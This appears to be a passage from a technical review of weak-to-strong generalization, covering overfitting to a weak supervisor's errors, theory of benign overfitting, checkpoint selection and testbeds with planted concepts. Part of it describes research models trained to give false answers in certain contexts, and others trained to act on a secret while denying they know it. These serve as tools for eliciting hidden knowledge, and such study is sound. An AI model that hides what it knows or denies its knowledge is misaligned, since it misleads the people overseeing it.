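Much of the evidence on fine-tuned language models resembles the first pattern, at least when the student is far stronger than its supervisor. When Burns and colleagues trained such students to predict human preferences, accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first epoch. The students had not yet seen any example twice, so they can't simply have been memorizing individual labels. They were probably learning the pattern of the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was small, accuracy typically rose throughout.

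On the preference task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and choosing the stopping point with true labels improved PGR by around 5 percentage points. For the language datasets, the figures given at the start imply that stopping on weak labels achieved only about a third of the possible benefit.

The main results also used different stopping rules for different tasks. The language students trained for up to two epochs, with early stopping on weak labels. The chess students trained for five epochs and the preference models for one, both without early stopping. Some of the difference in PGR between these tasks may come from these training schedules.

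The confidence loss, which rewards confident predictions, seems to work partly by reducing this overfitting. On the language datasets, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, early stopping based on true labels instead of weak ones improved PGR by 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors, because overfitting here means a fall from the student's own peak accuracy. If a large student rises to 90% and falls to 85% while a small one climbs steadily to 82%, the large student has overfitted more but still copied fewer errors.

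Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small low-rank update of each layer, but none of these standard regularization methods gave a significant improvement. By contrast, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning when 20–60% of labels were noisy, which that work attributes to the low-rank restriction limiting memorization. Both findings could be right, because a small update may have too little capacity to store thousands of unrelated errors but enough to learn one simple rule that produces many errors.

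The same review describes a study in which BERT, trained on noisy data to find names in text, went through three phases: fitting, settling and memorization. This fits the first account, but the student may learn a weak supervisor's errors so early that there is no settling phase in which to stop training.

### How fitting every error can be harmless

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, by Wu and Sahai, analyses a linear student with more features than training examples. A few of its features have high variance, and one of these determines the true label. Training finds the smallest weights that reproduce every weak label, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero. High-variance features affect the output more for the same weight, so this solution favours them. The student fits the remaining errors with tiny weights on a very large number of low-variance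 features, whose effects mostly cancel out on a new input.

Up to a scaling factor, the student's score on a new input is $\lambda x_* + g$, where the sign of $x_*$ is the true label and $g$ is independent noise. If both have unit variance, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan\lambda$$

The student's accuracy is 75% at $\lambda = 1$ and 97% at $\lambda = 10$. In the successful regime, $\lambda$ grows without limit as the problem gets larger, even though the supervisor's accuracy approaches random guessing. The student in this model could represent its supervisor exactly, so its success doesn't depend on being unable to copy the supervisor. Xue and colleagues' toy example, in which the error falls from 0.40 to 0.16, is also benign overfitting, since that student fits its training labels almost perfectly.

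The theorem also holds only if there aren't too many weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once the examples far outnumber the features. A linear head on 4,096 activations would reach that point with tens of thousands of examples, but a fully fine-tuned language model probably wouldn't if its billions of gradient features behave like the features of a linear model.

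In the simulations, supervisors learned from 50 true labels and students from between 50 and about 160 weak ones. The theory correctly predicted which settings would produce a gain. But a classifier that averaged the training examples, which approximates the first few steps of gradient descent, did significantly better than the one that fitted every label. Early stopping can therefore help even when overfitting is benign, and a drop in accuracy after its peak does not refute benign overfitting if the fully fitted student still clearly beats its supervisor.

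### How the amount of data changes the regime

Whether overfitting is benign can depend on the number of weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies artificial examples made of two signals and a patch of random noise. Each signal is either easy or hard. Hard signals occur with a positive or negative sign, so the linear supervisor can't use them, but the student, a two-layer neural network, can. As in the overlap theory of Shin and colleagues, the supervisor has to guess only on examples without an easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signals from examples that contain both kinds.

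In what they call the data-scarce regime, the student mainly memorizes noise and eventually fits all its labels. The result depends on the ratio

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d}$$

where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p_b$ the share of examples with both kinds of signal, $\|\nu\|$ the strength of the hard signals, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the input dimension. Above one constant, overfitting is benign. Below another, it is harmful, and the student's error is at least $0.12\,p_h$, where $p_h$ is the share of hard-only examples. The supervisor's error is about $0.5\,p_h$, so harmful overfitting in this sense doesn't rule out a gain.

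In the data-abundant regime, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorizes noise. Oh and colleagues prove that in this regime, at some early point in training, the student fits every correct weak label and none of the wrong ones.

They tested this with 30% hard-only examples. The supervisor was 85.1% accurate, as expected if it guessed on that 30%.

| Weak labels | What happened during training | Result |
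|---|---|---|
| 75 | The student fitted every training label | Test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | Training accuracy rose first, then test accuracy | The student finished above its supervisor |
| 20,000 | Test accuracy became nearly perfect while many wrong labels were still unfitted | Test accuracy fell as training continued |

With their settings, the ratio is about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000, so the change from harmful to benign overfitting is in the predicted direction. However, the simulation is not a strict test of the theorem, which requires the input dimension to exceed the square of the number of examples that trained the supervisor. The dimension was 2,000, and the supervisor had 5,000 examples.

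Oh and colleagues observed the late decline but did not prove that it must occur. They suggest that it results from how the training loss weights examples. The logistic loss gives each example a weight of $1/(1+e^z)$, where the margin $z$ is positive if the student agrees with the label. A correctly labelled example with a margin of 4 gets a weight of 0.018, while a wrongly labelled one with a margin of −4 gets 0.982, about 55 times as much. A minority of wrong labels can therefore make the student unlearn the hard signals.

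They also trained image classifiers to label pairs of handwritten digits as odd or even, after making some digits almost invisible and surrounding each digit with noise. All students trained for 300 epochs.

| Weak labels | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | −1.4 points |
| 1,000 | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | +0.7 |

Oh and colleagues consider this rise and fall consistent with their theory. The evidence for the fall is weak because each figure averages only five runs. The gain drops by 1.7 points between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the supervisor's and student's results vary independently. Final accuracies also can't show that the students with more data had passed an earlier peak.

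Other simulations point to a similar decline. In their study of pretraining, Yao and colleagues extended fine-tuning from 30 steps to 2,000 and found that well-pretrained students quickly overtook the supervisor, then lost their advantage by fitting its systematic errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that has a hard skill from pretraining and learns an easier one from its supervisor. The student can forget the hard skill if it trains too long on the supervisor's labels. An experimenter can look for this forgetting in a language model by tracking the student's accuracy on questions it answered correctly before fine-tuning but the supervisor gets wrong.

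None of these theoretical studies tested its predictions about training length on language models. The language model evidence for a decline comes from Burns and colleagues and from the epoch experiment with GPT-2 and Pythia. It is still unknown whether a language model can fit all of a real supervisor's errors and keep its gain, partly because fine-tuning runs of one or two epochs probably end long before the student has fitted every label.

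### Better accuracy is not evidence of less overfitting

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, by Shi and colleagues, attributes poor results on mathematics problems to overfitting and tries to prevent it by removing wrong labels. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions on which enough of the answers agreed. They then trained Llama 3 70B on the most common answers to those questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic dataset, rose from 75.2% to 80.3%. The trained student then answered the discarded questions. After the researchers added its consistent answers to the training set, accuracy reached 81.5%.

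The paper measures accuracy, PGR, how many of the labels left after filtering are correct, and the mix of questions. Filtering makes the labels more accurate, which should help a student whether or not it memorizes errors. To attribute the improvement to less overfitting, an experimenter would have to track how closely the student fits wrong labels with and without filtering, and compare the filtered run with an unfiltered one that stops earlier. All the paper's runs lasted two epochs.

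Filtering can also make the training set easier. On MATH, a set of harder problems, stricter thresholds lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. As the threshold became stricter, accuracy first improved and then fell. Strict filtering can therefore reduce a student's accuracy by leaving fewer hard questions to train on, even if the student overfits less.

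### Choosing a checkpoint without leaking true labels

The diagnostic procedure needs true labels at every checkpoint. This use of true labels is legitimate as long as the experimenter uses them only to describe the curve, not to choose which checkpoint to report as the result.

Picking the best of many checkpoints on the test set also inflates the result by chance. If 20 checkpoints had equal true accuracy and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would score about 1.9 points too high on average. The bias is smaller in practice because all checkpoints are scored on the same test questions, and Burns and colleagues say only that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh test examples removes this bias but not the leak.

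True labels can also leak through other settings. In the GSM8K experiment by Shi and colleagues, accuracy after the first stage ranged from 79.0% to 80.3% across four filtering thresholds, and the headline figure is the highest of these. Their results imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the choice of threshold could change PGR by 23 points.

Choosing the checkpoint that agrees most with held-out weak labels avoids the leak, but it works badly when the student can learn the supervisor's errors. Suppose the first student in the illustrative table matches 95% of the supervisor's correct test labels at both checkpoints. Its agreement with the supervisor then rises from 79% to 90% while its accuracy falls from 93% to 82%, so this rule picks the less accurate checkpoint. If the label errors were random flips, copying them in training couldn't raise held-out agreement,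 and the rule would tend to pick the more accurate checkpoint. A stopping rule that works on simulated noise may therefore fail with a real supervisor.

A small set of trusted true labels is more informative, but 100 random examples are barely enough. If two checkpoints give different answers on 10% of questions and one is 4 points more accurate, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Labelling 100 questions on which the checkpoints disagree reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points. The experimenter should report how many trusted labels were available and give the same labels to competing methods, including a strong model trained directly on them. If people can only verify easy questions, the trusted set may also favour a checkpoint that has become worse on hard ones.

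A fixed schedule uses no true labels from the task if the experimenter sets it in advance, preferably on other datasets. It may stop too early or too late, but it doesn't favour checkpoints that agree with the supervisor's errors. This makes it the best choice for the main result when testing a theory. The experimenter can also report the best checkpoint's accuracy under true labels as an upper limit. The difference between the two accuracies estimates how much the student lost by stopping at the wrong time.

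## Building a testbed with a known true concept

Even with a training schedule fixed in advance, a failed prediction on a natural task is hard to interpret. The theory's assumption may be false for that task, the experimenter may have measured the assumed quantity badly, or the benchmark's "true" labels may be wrong.

Wrong benchmark labels distort the measured gain most when the supervisor makes the same mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 20% of yes/no questions, and the benchmark labels are also wrong on a fifth of these (4% of all questions). The student corrects all the shared mistakes and half of the others. Its real accuracy is 92%, a gain of 12 points. Scored against the benchmark, the supervisor gets 84% and the student 88%, so the measured gain is only 4 points, a third of the real one.

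A gain on a natural task is also ambiguous, because accuracy alone doesn't show where the student's knowledge came from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* lists three sources: the student's own latent knowledge, latent knowledge that only the supervisor has, and what the supervisor learned from its true labels.

An experimenter who defines the true concept knows every correct answer and can control what each model learns before the experiment. They can then violate one assumption while the others still hold.

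### A random network as the truth

Charikar and colleagues used a five-layer neural network with random weights as the true representation. It turns 8 input numbers into 16 features, and every task is a random linear function of those features. The researchers gave the supervisor and the student different imperfect versions of this representation, created by either pretraining or perturbation. For pretraining, they trained a 2-layer network for the supervisor and an 8-layer network for the student on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. For perturbation, they added random noise to copies of the true network's weights, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the supervisor and 0.01 for the student.

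They then froze both representations and drew 100 new tasks. For each task, the supervisor learned a linear layer from 2,000 true labels and then labelled 2,000 new inputs. The student learned its own linear layer from those inputs and the supervisor's labels.

| Run | Supervisor | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | Pretrained, 2 layers | The true representation | Gain about equal to misfit |
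| Non-realizable, pretraining | Pretrained, 2 layers | Pretrained, 8 layers | Gain about equal to misfit |
| Non-realizable, perturbation | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.01 | Gain about equal to misfit |
| Swapped roles, pretraining | Pretrained, 8 layers | Pretrained, 2 layers | Loss of accuracy about equal to misfit |
| Swapped roles, perturbation | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.05 | Loss of accuracy about equal to misfit |
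| Little pretraining data | Pretrained, 2 layers | Pretrained, 8 layers | Similar to the swapped runs |

The match in the realizable run mostly checks the algebra. The student fits 16 weights to 2,000 noise-free labels, so sampling error is tiny and the theorem's conditions hold almost exactly. The non-realizable runs are more informative, because the theorem allows an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ there and the plots show little sign of one.

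The result of swapping the roles also follows from the earlier formula for linear students, in which the gain is the misfit minus twice an inner product. If the supervisor is nearly perfect, any part of the weak labels that the student doesn't fit is a part of the truth that the student can't express. The inner product then equals the misfit $m$, and the gain is $m - 2m = -m$.

In the last run, the researchers cut pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The larger, 8-layer network then learned a worse representation than the 2-layer one, so parameter count is an unreliable guide to which model should be the student. It is safer to train both on true labels and compare their errors.

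An experimenter could also control realizability by changing the number of pretraining tasks. Ten linear tasks depend on only ten combinations of the 16 true features, so pretraining does little to make the student learn the rest. The experimenter could lower the number step by step, measure $\varepsilon$ each time, and record where gain and misfit start to differ.

### The same testbed with classes

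Mulgund and Pabbaraju adapted this testbed to classification. They kept the design of the true network and the two pretrained representations, but made each task a random logistic regression with 2, 10, 50 or 100 classes. The experimenter knows the true class probabilities exactly, so an ambiguous question can't be mistaken for failed realizability. They trained the student as in their text experiments, with 100 heads.

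Gain and misfit were nearly equal across the 100 tasks, though with more scatter at 100 classes. So the training method alone can't explain why misfit exceeded gain on natural text, which supports their view that failed realizability was a major cause.

They suggest that the scatter at 100 classes reflects the theorem's error term, which grows with $\sqrt{c/k}$ for $c$ classes and $k$ heads. With 100 heads, this factor is 0.14 for two classes and 1 for 100 classes. Sampling error could also produce the scatter, because the student trains on 2,000 examples in both cases, but its heads have 1,600 weights in total for two classes and 158,400 for 100 classes. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding heads in one series of runs and training examples in another.

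### A student that has to find the concept

The students in these testbeds keep their features fixed. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, planted a concept that the student can learn only by changing its features. The true score of an input $x$ is a sum over $K$ tasks,

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k \cdot x)$$

so each task depends on $x$ along a single direction $\theta_k$. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. For the target task, its neurons start inside a low-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction, but they point in random directions within it. The student therefore knows roughly where the concept is without knowing the concept itself. This is a simple model of the idea that pretraining leaves a concept present but not salient.

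In the researchers' simulation, inputs have 1,024 dimensions and the subspace has 128. The true directions of the two tasks have an inner product of 0.3. The supervisor is a network of three neurons that already point almost exactly in the target direction. The researchers compared two ways of training the student.

| | Weak-to-strong training | Ordinary supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A nonlinear transformation of the supervisor's output | True scores for the target task |
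| Inputs | 90% from the target subspace | Spread over all 1,024 dimensions |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 20 million |
| Target neurons | Those with a suitable start reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction | Had not yet converged |
| Neurons for the other task | Kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction | Drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction |

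Ordinary fine-tuning thus overwrote the other task before the student had learned the target. Because the inputs and the transformation changed along with the labels, the results don't show that weak labels are better than true ones. The comparison lacks a control student trained on true scores with the same inputs and transformation.

Awano and Suzuki argue that restricting the inputs helps for any transformation. Their method needs on the order of $s^{3/2}$ examples for a subspace of dimension $s$, while any method that draws inputs from all $d$ dimensions needs on the order of $d$. By this comparison, their method needs fewer examples only if $s$ is below $d^{2/3}$. The simulation doesn't test this claim, because $s$ is 128 and $d^{2/3}$ is about 102.

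They also count the student as stronger because it learns the target task and keeps the other one, which the supervisor never knew, rather than because it gains accuracy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student has a smaller alignment error than the supervisor on the target task. Under the stated noise settings, the supervisor's neurons appear to have an alignment of about 0.995, which is better than the student's 0.95. The testbed is best suited to studying what a student forgets, though the analysis covers only the directions of the neurons, not the accuracy of a fully trained student.

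### Language models with planted errors

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) plants known errors in real language models by fine-tuning each model to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and to follow a false rule when it contains "Bob". The false rules imitate plausible mistakes instead of just reversing the answer.

| Question | Rule for "Bob" |
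|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Say yes if the stated result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this review positive? | Say yes if it contains any of about 2,000 positive words |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Say yes if its longitude is above zero |

They produced 96 of these "quirky" models from 12 datasets and eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in Alice's contexts only, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts. Probes for Bob's labels had an area under the ROC curve of 0.53 at predicting the truth, and probes for the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered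 89%.

The truth therefore remained readable while the model gave false answers. A logistic regression trained on true labels scored 0.862 in Bob's contexts and 0.867 in Alice's. Transfer worked best from middle layers, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. So a student that copies its supervisor's errors may still represent the right answers, and a probe on its final layer could miss them.

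This conclusion may be too optimistic for weak-to-strong training. Throughout fine-tuning, the quirky models were trained to answer correctly in Alice's contexts, which could have preserved their representation of the truth. A student trained only on weak labels has no such set of reliably correct examples.

Planting the concept can also fail. Mallen and colleagues found that some models had difficulty learning the false rules for state capitals and for book authors. For capitals, the two reference scores were 0.89 and 0.93, and the share of the gap recovered ranged from −0.93 to −8.43 across methods. These negative shares mostly reflect the small denominator, the 0.04 gap between the two scores. Before testing a theory, the experimenter has to confirm that the model follows the planted rule.

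Later projects planted knowledge that a model uses but doesn't state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data or prompts. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), also led by Cywiński, trained three families of models to act on a secret and deny knowing it. One model writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as background and trains a second persona inside a model to report what the model knows. These projects supply methods for planting knowledge, but they don't test theories of weak supervision because they aim to reveal what one model hides.

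### A design for text

The following design combines these elements into a weak-to-strong experiment. The particular numbers are only suggestions.

1. Invent 400 companies and assign each at random to one of two guilds. The true label of a text is the guild of the company it describes, which no pretrained model can know.
2. Choose a decoy that is easy to read in the text, such as whether it mentions rain. In most texts, rain should point to the correct guild. In the remaining share, $c$, it should point to the wrong one. These are the conflict texts.
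3. Have the supervisor follow the decoy in a fraction $q$ of the conflict texts and the true rule everywhere else. Its error rate is then $cq$.
4. Vary the student's prior exposure by continuing its pretraining on 0, 1, 10 or 100 documents per company that reveal its guild. Give control students equally many documents about the same companies that don't reveal it.
5. Before training on weak labels, probe each student for the guilds, using different companies to train and test the probe.
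6. Train the student on weak labels for 300 companies and test it on the other 100, so that it can't succeed by memorizing labels.

A short program can produce the weak labels at first, since it gives exact control over $q$. The experimenter can then replace it with a small quirky model that has learned the guilds, putting "Bob" in the prompt for a fraction $q$ of the texts and "Alice" in the rest. The student should see the texts without the names, because it could otherwise learn from them which labels are reliable.

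The values of $c$ and $q$ matter separately. The table compares two settings in which the supervisor is 88% accurate, assuming unlimited data and a student that can always read the decoy.

| | 40% conflict texts, decoy followed in 30% of them | 16% conflict texts, decoy followed in 75% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 88% | 88% |
| Student that can't read the guilds | 60% | 84% |
| Student that can read them but has no preference between the rules | 100% | 84% |
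| Student with a strong preference for the true rule | 100% | 100% |

On conflict texts, most labels agree with the true rule in the 40% setting and with the decoy in the 16% setting. The 40% setting therefore tests whether the concept is available to the student, and the 16% setting tests whether pretraining biases the student towards it.

Other changes can target other assumptions:

- **Expansion.** Compare a decoy that paraphrasing often removes, such as the word "rain", with one that it preserves, such as whether the events take place in bad weather. If the supervisor always follows the decoy ($q = 1$), paraphrasing should correct its labels far more often for the word.
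- **Realizability.** Freeze the student and delete the directions that a probe uses to read the guilds, then check with a new probe that the information is gone.
- **Matching data.** Set the conflict share separately for the supervisor's training texts and the student's, because Liu and colleagues found that gains tend to shrink as the two diverge.
- **Overfitting.** Vary the number of weak labels, as Oh and colleagues did with artificial signals.
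- **Source of knowledge.** Reveal some guilds only to the supervisor and others only to the student, then score new texts about each group of companies separately.

### What each outcome would show

If accuracy in the 40% setting rises with the number of revealing documents but not with the number of control documents, and probe accuracy rises too, the availability of the concept is causing the gain. If the control documents help just as much, familiarity with the companies is the more likely cause.

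If a student shows no gain even though a probe predicts the guilds accurately, the experimenter should check which texts the student gets wrong. If nearly all the errors are on the conflict texts, the student has selected the decoy, and linear availability was not sufficient. Errors spread evenly over all texts suggest that training failed for some other reason, such as too few weak labels.

In the 16% setting, accuracy that stays at 84% despite heavy exposure would mean the student only follows the majority of the labels. Accuracy above 88% would be good evidence that prior knowledge can outweigh the labels. To rule out early stopping as the cause, the experimenter should continue training and check that the advantage lasts.

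Students without any exposure are a control that natural tasks can't offer. In the 40% setting they should score about 60% on the held-out companies, because the decoy is the only clue to those companies' guilds in the text or in their training. A much higher score would mean the data leak the answer, for example through the companies' names.

The student's accuracy may change abruptly with exposure. In the simulations by Yao and colleagues, students beat the supervisor only after the alignment between pretraining and the true concept passed a threshold. A few widely spaced exposure levels could miss such a transition, so more levels are worth adding wherever accuracy changes quickly.

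The number of companies limits the precision of measured accuracy more than the number of texts does. If a student tends to get a company's guild right in every text or wrong in every text, 100 held-out companies give a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, however many texts describe each one. Repeating the random assignment of guilds with new companies improves the estimate more than writing more texts about the same companies.

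### From planted to natural concepts

Success in a planted setting shows that the assumed mechanism can produce a gain in a language model, but not that it produces the gains on natural tasks. A guild that a student has just learned about from 100 documents may be far more prominent in its activations than a concept it learned gradually in pretraining. A real supervisor also makes many kinds of mistakes, most of them less regular than those caused by a single decoy. Natural concepts also have borderline cases, which a random assignment of companies lacks.

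The method of planting can also affect the results. When Mallen and colleagues repeated their main test on models fine-tuned in full instead of with LoRA, a simple probe based on the difference between average activations for true and false statements recovered 57% of the gap, down from 68%. With Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts lowered the average share recovered across all probing methods from 63% to 41%. A result that holds for only one method of planting is unlikely to hold for concepts that nobody planted.

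A failed prediction in the testbed can be more informative than a successful one. If a theorem covers the setup exactly and its prediction fails, the likely cause is a mistake in the code or the measurements. If the prediction extends a theorem, for instance from linear heads to full fine-tuning, and fails when all the other conditions hold, that is evidence against the extension.

To test whether a planted result transfers to natural tasks, an experimenter can fit a curve on the testbed relating gain to probe accuracy at a fixed supervisor error rate and conflict share. They can then measure probe accuracy on several natural tasks, choose supervisors with the same error rate, and record the predicted gains before training any students. The conflict share has no exact counterpart on a natural task, but the experimenter can estimate how learnable the supervisor's errors are by training a model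 to predict them. If the predicted gains are wrong even for tasks with similarly learnable errors, the planted concept was probably a poor model of the natural ones.

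## Varying the capability gap and the task family

Experiments on the capability gap change the models, while the planted tests keep both models fixed and change the concept. The capability-gap experiments are most directly relevant to people supervising much more capable systems. Theories that predict the same results for an ordinary pair of models can also predict different results when the gap is wide.

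### Ways to vary the gap

| Method | What stays the same | What changes along with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the student | The weak labels, errors included | The ceiling, and often the student's pretraining data, model family and best learning rate |
| Weaken the supervisor | The student and its ceiling | The accuracy, confidence and error pattern of the labels |
| Use checkpoints of one model as students | The weak labels, the architecture and the parameter count | The amount of pretraining text, and therefore the ceiling |

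Enlarging the student is a good way to test theories about how students copy their supervisor's mistakes, because every student trains on the same mistakes. Weakening the supervisor changes the mistakes. The method of weakening it also matters, because a smaller supervisor may lack a concept altogether, whereas one trained on fewer true labels may only make noisier predictions.

Using pretraining checkpoints as students varies the capability gap without changing the architecture or model family. In the pretraining study by Yao and colleagues described earlier, students from the earliest checkpoints showed no gain. However, an early checkpoint may perform worse than the supervisor even when it trains on true labels, in which case the missing gain is not evidence about wide capability gaps. Plotting every checkpoint's performance after training on true labels would show when the student becomes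 stronger than the supervisor.

Parameter count is a poor measure of the gap because it doesn't reflect the amount or quality of a model's training text. EleutherAI converts parameter count to compute by assuming that the amount of training text grows in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Its student has 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor, or about 256 times the compute. By the same rule, the student of Wen and colleagues has 64 times its supervisor's compute, but it belongs to a later generation of Qwen models, which the rule doesn't account for. It is safer to define the gap as the ceiling's accuracy on the task minus the supervisor's, and to report size and compute separately.

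The experimenter also has to say whether a trend is in the gain or in PGR. Suppose a supervisor with 60% accuracy trains three students of increasing size.

| Ceiling | Student | Gain in accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 4 points | 40% |
| 80% | 66% | 6 points | 30% |
| 90% | 67% | 7 points | 23% |

As student size increases, the gain rises and PGR falls. Most of the theories predict the gain, but most published plots of the capability gap show PGR.

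### Results across the GPT-4 family

Burns and colleagues tested many combinations of supervisor and student, using models that span seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, which appears to be the widest range with published results. The models share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, which removes two of the usual confounders.

| Task | PGR at wide gaps | PGR for the most favourable pairs | Larger student, same supervisor | What helped most |
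|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification, 22 datasets | Above 20% | Often above 50%, for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss: median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors | Above 40%, at small gaps | PGR falls | Bootstrapping through intermediate models |
| Predicting preferences between chatbot replies | About 10% | Almost never above 20% | PGR roughly constant | Extra training on unlabelled dialogue: PGR up by 10–20% |

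The language figures are medians over datasets. For a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, the paper's introduction gives a typical recovery of about half the gap, while the detailed results start at about 25% for the smallest supervisor. The two figures are presumably for supervisors of different sizes, so quoting either one without naming the supervisor could mislead.

With the smallest chess supervisors, the student's accuracy hardly changed as the student grew, while the ceiling kept rising. Some of the large students solved fewer puzzles than the same pretrained model did without fine-tuning. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor and still be less accurate than it was before fine-tuning. Gain and PGR alone don't show this, so every plot of the gap should include the student's accuracy before fine-tuning.

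The same baseline matters for language tasks. On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues gave models five solved examples in the prompt. When the examples had correct answers, the largest models became competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. When the examples had weak labels, these models matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Large students seem to respond better to supervision, but this may be partly because these tasks are easy to elicit from them. Burns and colleagues point out that many of the tasks probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form.

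### The confidence loss

The confidence loss mixes the weak label with the student's own current prediction. If $f$ is the student's probability for the positive class, $f_w$ is the weak label and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, and using this loss is the same as training on the target $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f$. Suppose the weak label is 0 and the student's prediction leans towards 1. The target is then 0.5 when $\alpha = 0.5$, which favours neither answer, and 0.75 when $\alpha = 0.75$, which reinforces the student's prediction. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student learns the task from the weak labels before its own predictions carry much weight.

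The benefit of the loss depended strongly on the capability gap. Small students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training, and it helped most at the widest gaps. The benefit also varied between datasets. Students recovered nearly the whole performance gap on many of them, even with the smallest supervisors, but on some the loss hardly helped or lowered accuracy, for example where larger models did worse even with true labels.

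However, student size is confounded with the maximum $\alpha$, which Burns and colleagues set to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. As the example shows, a student can overrule a confident weak label at 0.75 but only cancel it at 0.5. Some of the advantage at wide gaps may come from this setting, and testing the same values of $\alpha$ at every size would show how much.

The loss also uses the class proportions, which the supervisor doesn't provide. The researchers chose the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counts as positive, which was correct for their balanced datasets. This choice had little effect for most pairs but made a significant difference in a few. If the proportions were unknown, the experimenter would have to estimate them from the weak labels.

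The benefit of another method also depended on the supervisor. Training only on the supervisor's most confident 5–20% of examples in each class helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70–80%. Whether a method appears useful in a test with a single supervisor can therefore depend on which supervisor the experimenter picked.

### Bootstrapping

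In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a still larger one. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models on chess. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task. They find this unsurprising because PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap widened, which left less for smaller steps to improve.

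Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so a three-step chain used 150,000 weakly labelled puzzles, while direct training used 50,000. A fair control would train the large student directly on all 150,000, or reuse the same 50,000 at every step of the chain.

The projection argument from the section on misfit can explain only part of the result. If each larger student can represent everything the smaller ones can, and data are unlimited, the first intermediate student doesn't reproduce the errors it can't represent. The next student then fits the first one's predictions perfectly, so nothing improves after the first step. This chain still beats direct training if the largest student would have copied the errors that the small one dropped, but accuracy can't keep rising along the chain. On chess, the later students must therefore have contributed something of their own, presumably what they learned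 in pretraining.

### The replication with open models

EleutherAI found gains on 21 datasets, but its training included the confidence term with $\alpha = 0.5$ by default. Its results therefore replicate weak-to-strong generalization, but not quite under the plain training used in the original experiments.

Its attempts to improve on this mostly failed:

- Relabelling the training data with the trained student, then training a fresh copy on the new labels, gave no consistent improvement over two rounds.
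- Penalizing uncertain predictions directly, or training only on examples where the student was unsure, was not convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.
- Simple classifiers on the student's middle-layer activations did worse than the fine-tuned student on many datasets, whether they made the final predictions, relabelled the data or chose which 10% of it to discard. They occasionally did better.

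Only the confidence term showed signs of helping. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, with one-sided p-values of 0.135 in a paired t-test and 0.079 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. EleutherAI calls this weak evidence.

With 21 datasets, a p-value of 0.135 implies that the mean improvement was only about a quarter of the standard deviation between datasets. If that ratio is right, a t-test would need about 100 datasets to detect the effect reliably. A sign test, which only counts wins and losses, would give a p-value of 0.013 for 16 wins out of 21. The tests disagree because the confidence term's gains tended to be small, while some of its five losses must have been relatively large. Neither the average improvement nor the number of wins shows this. Choosing the sign test after seeing the results would be another way of exaggerating the effect.

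EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Its failed interventions are consistent with that, but also with a capability gap too small for the interventions to matter. EleutherAI estimates that its pair of models lies in a region where the confidence loss made little difference for Burns and colleagues either.

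### Newer students and automated researchers

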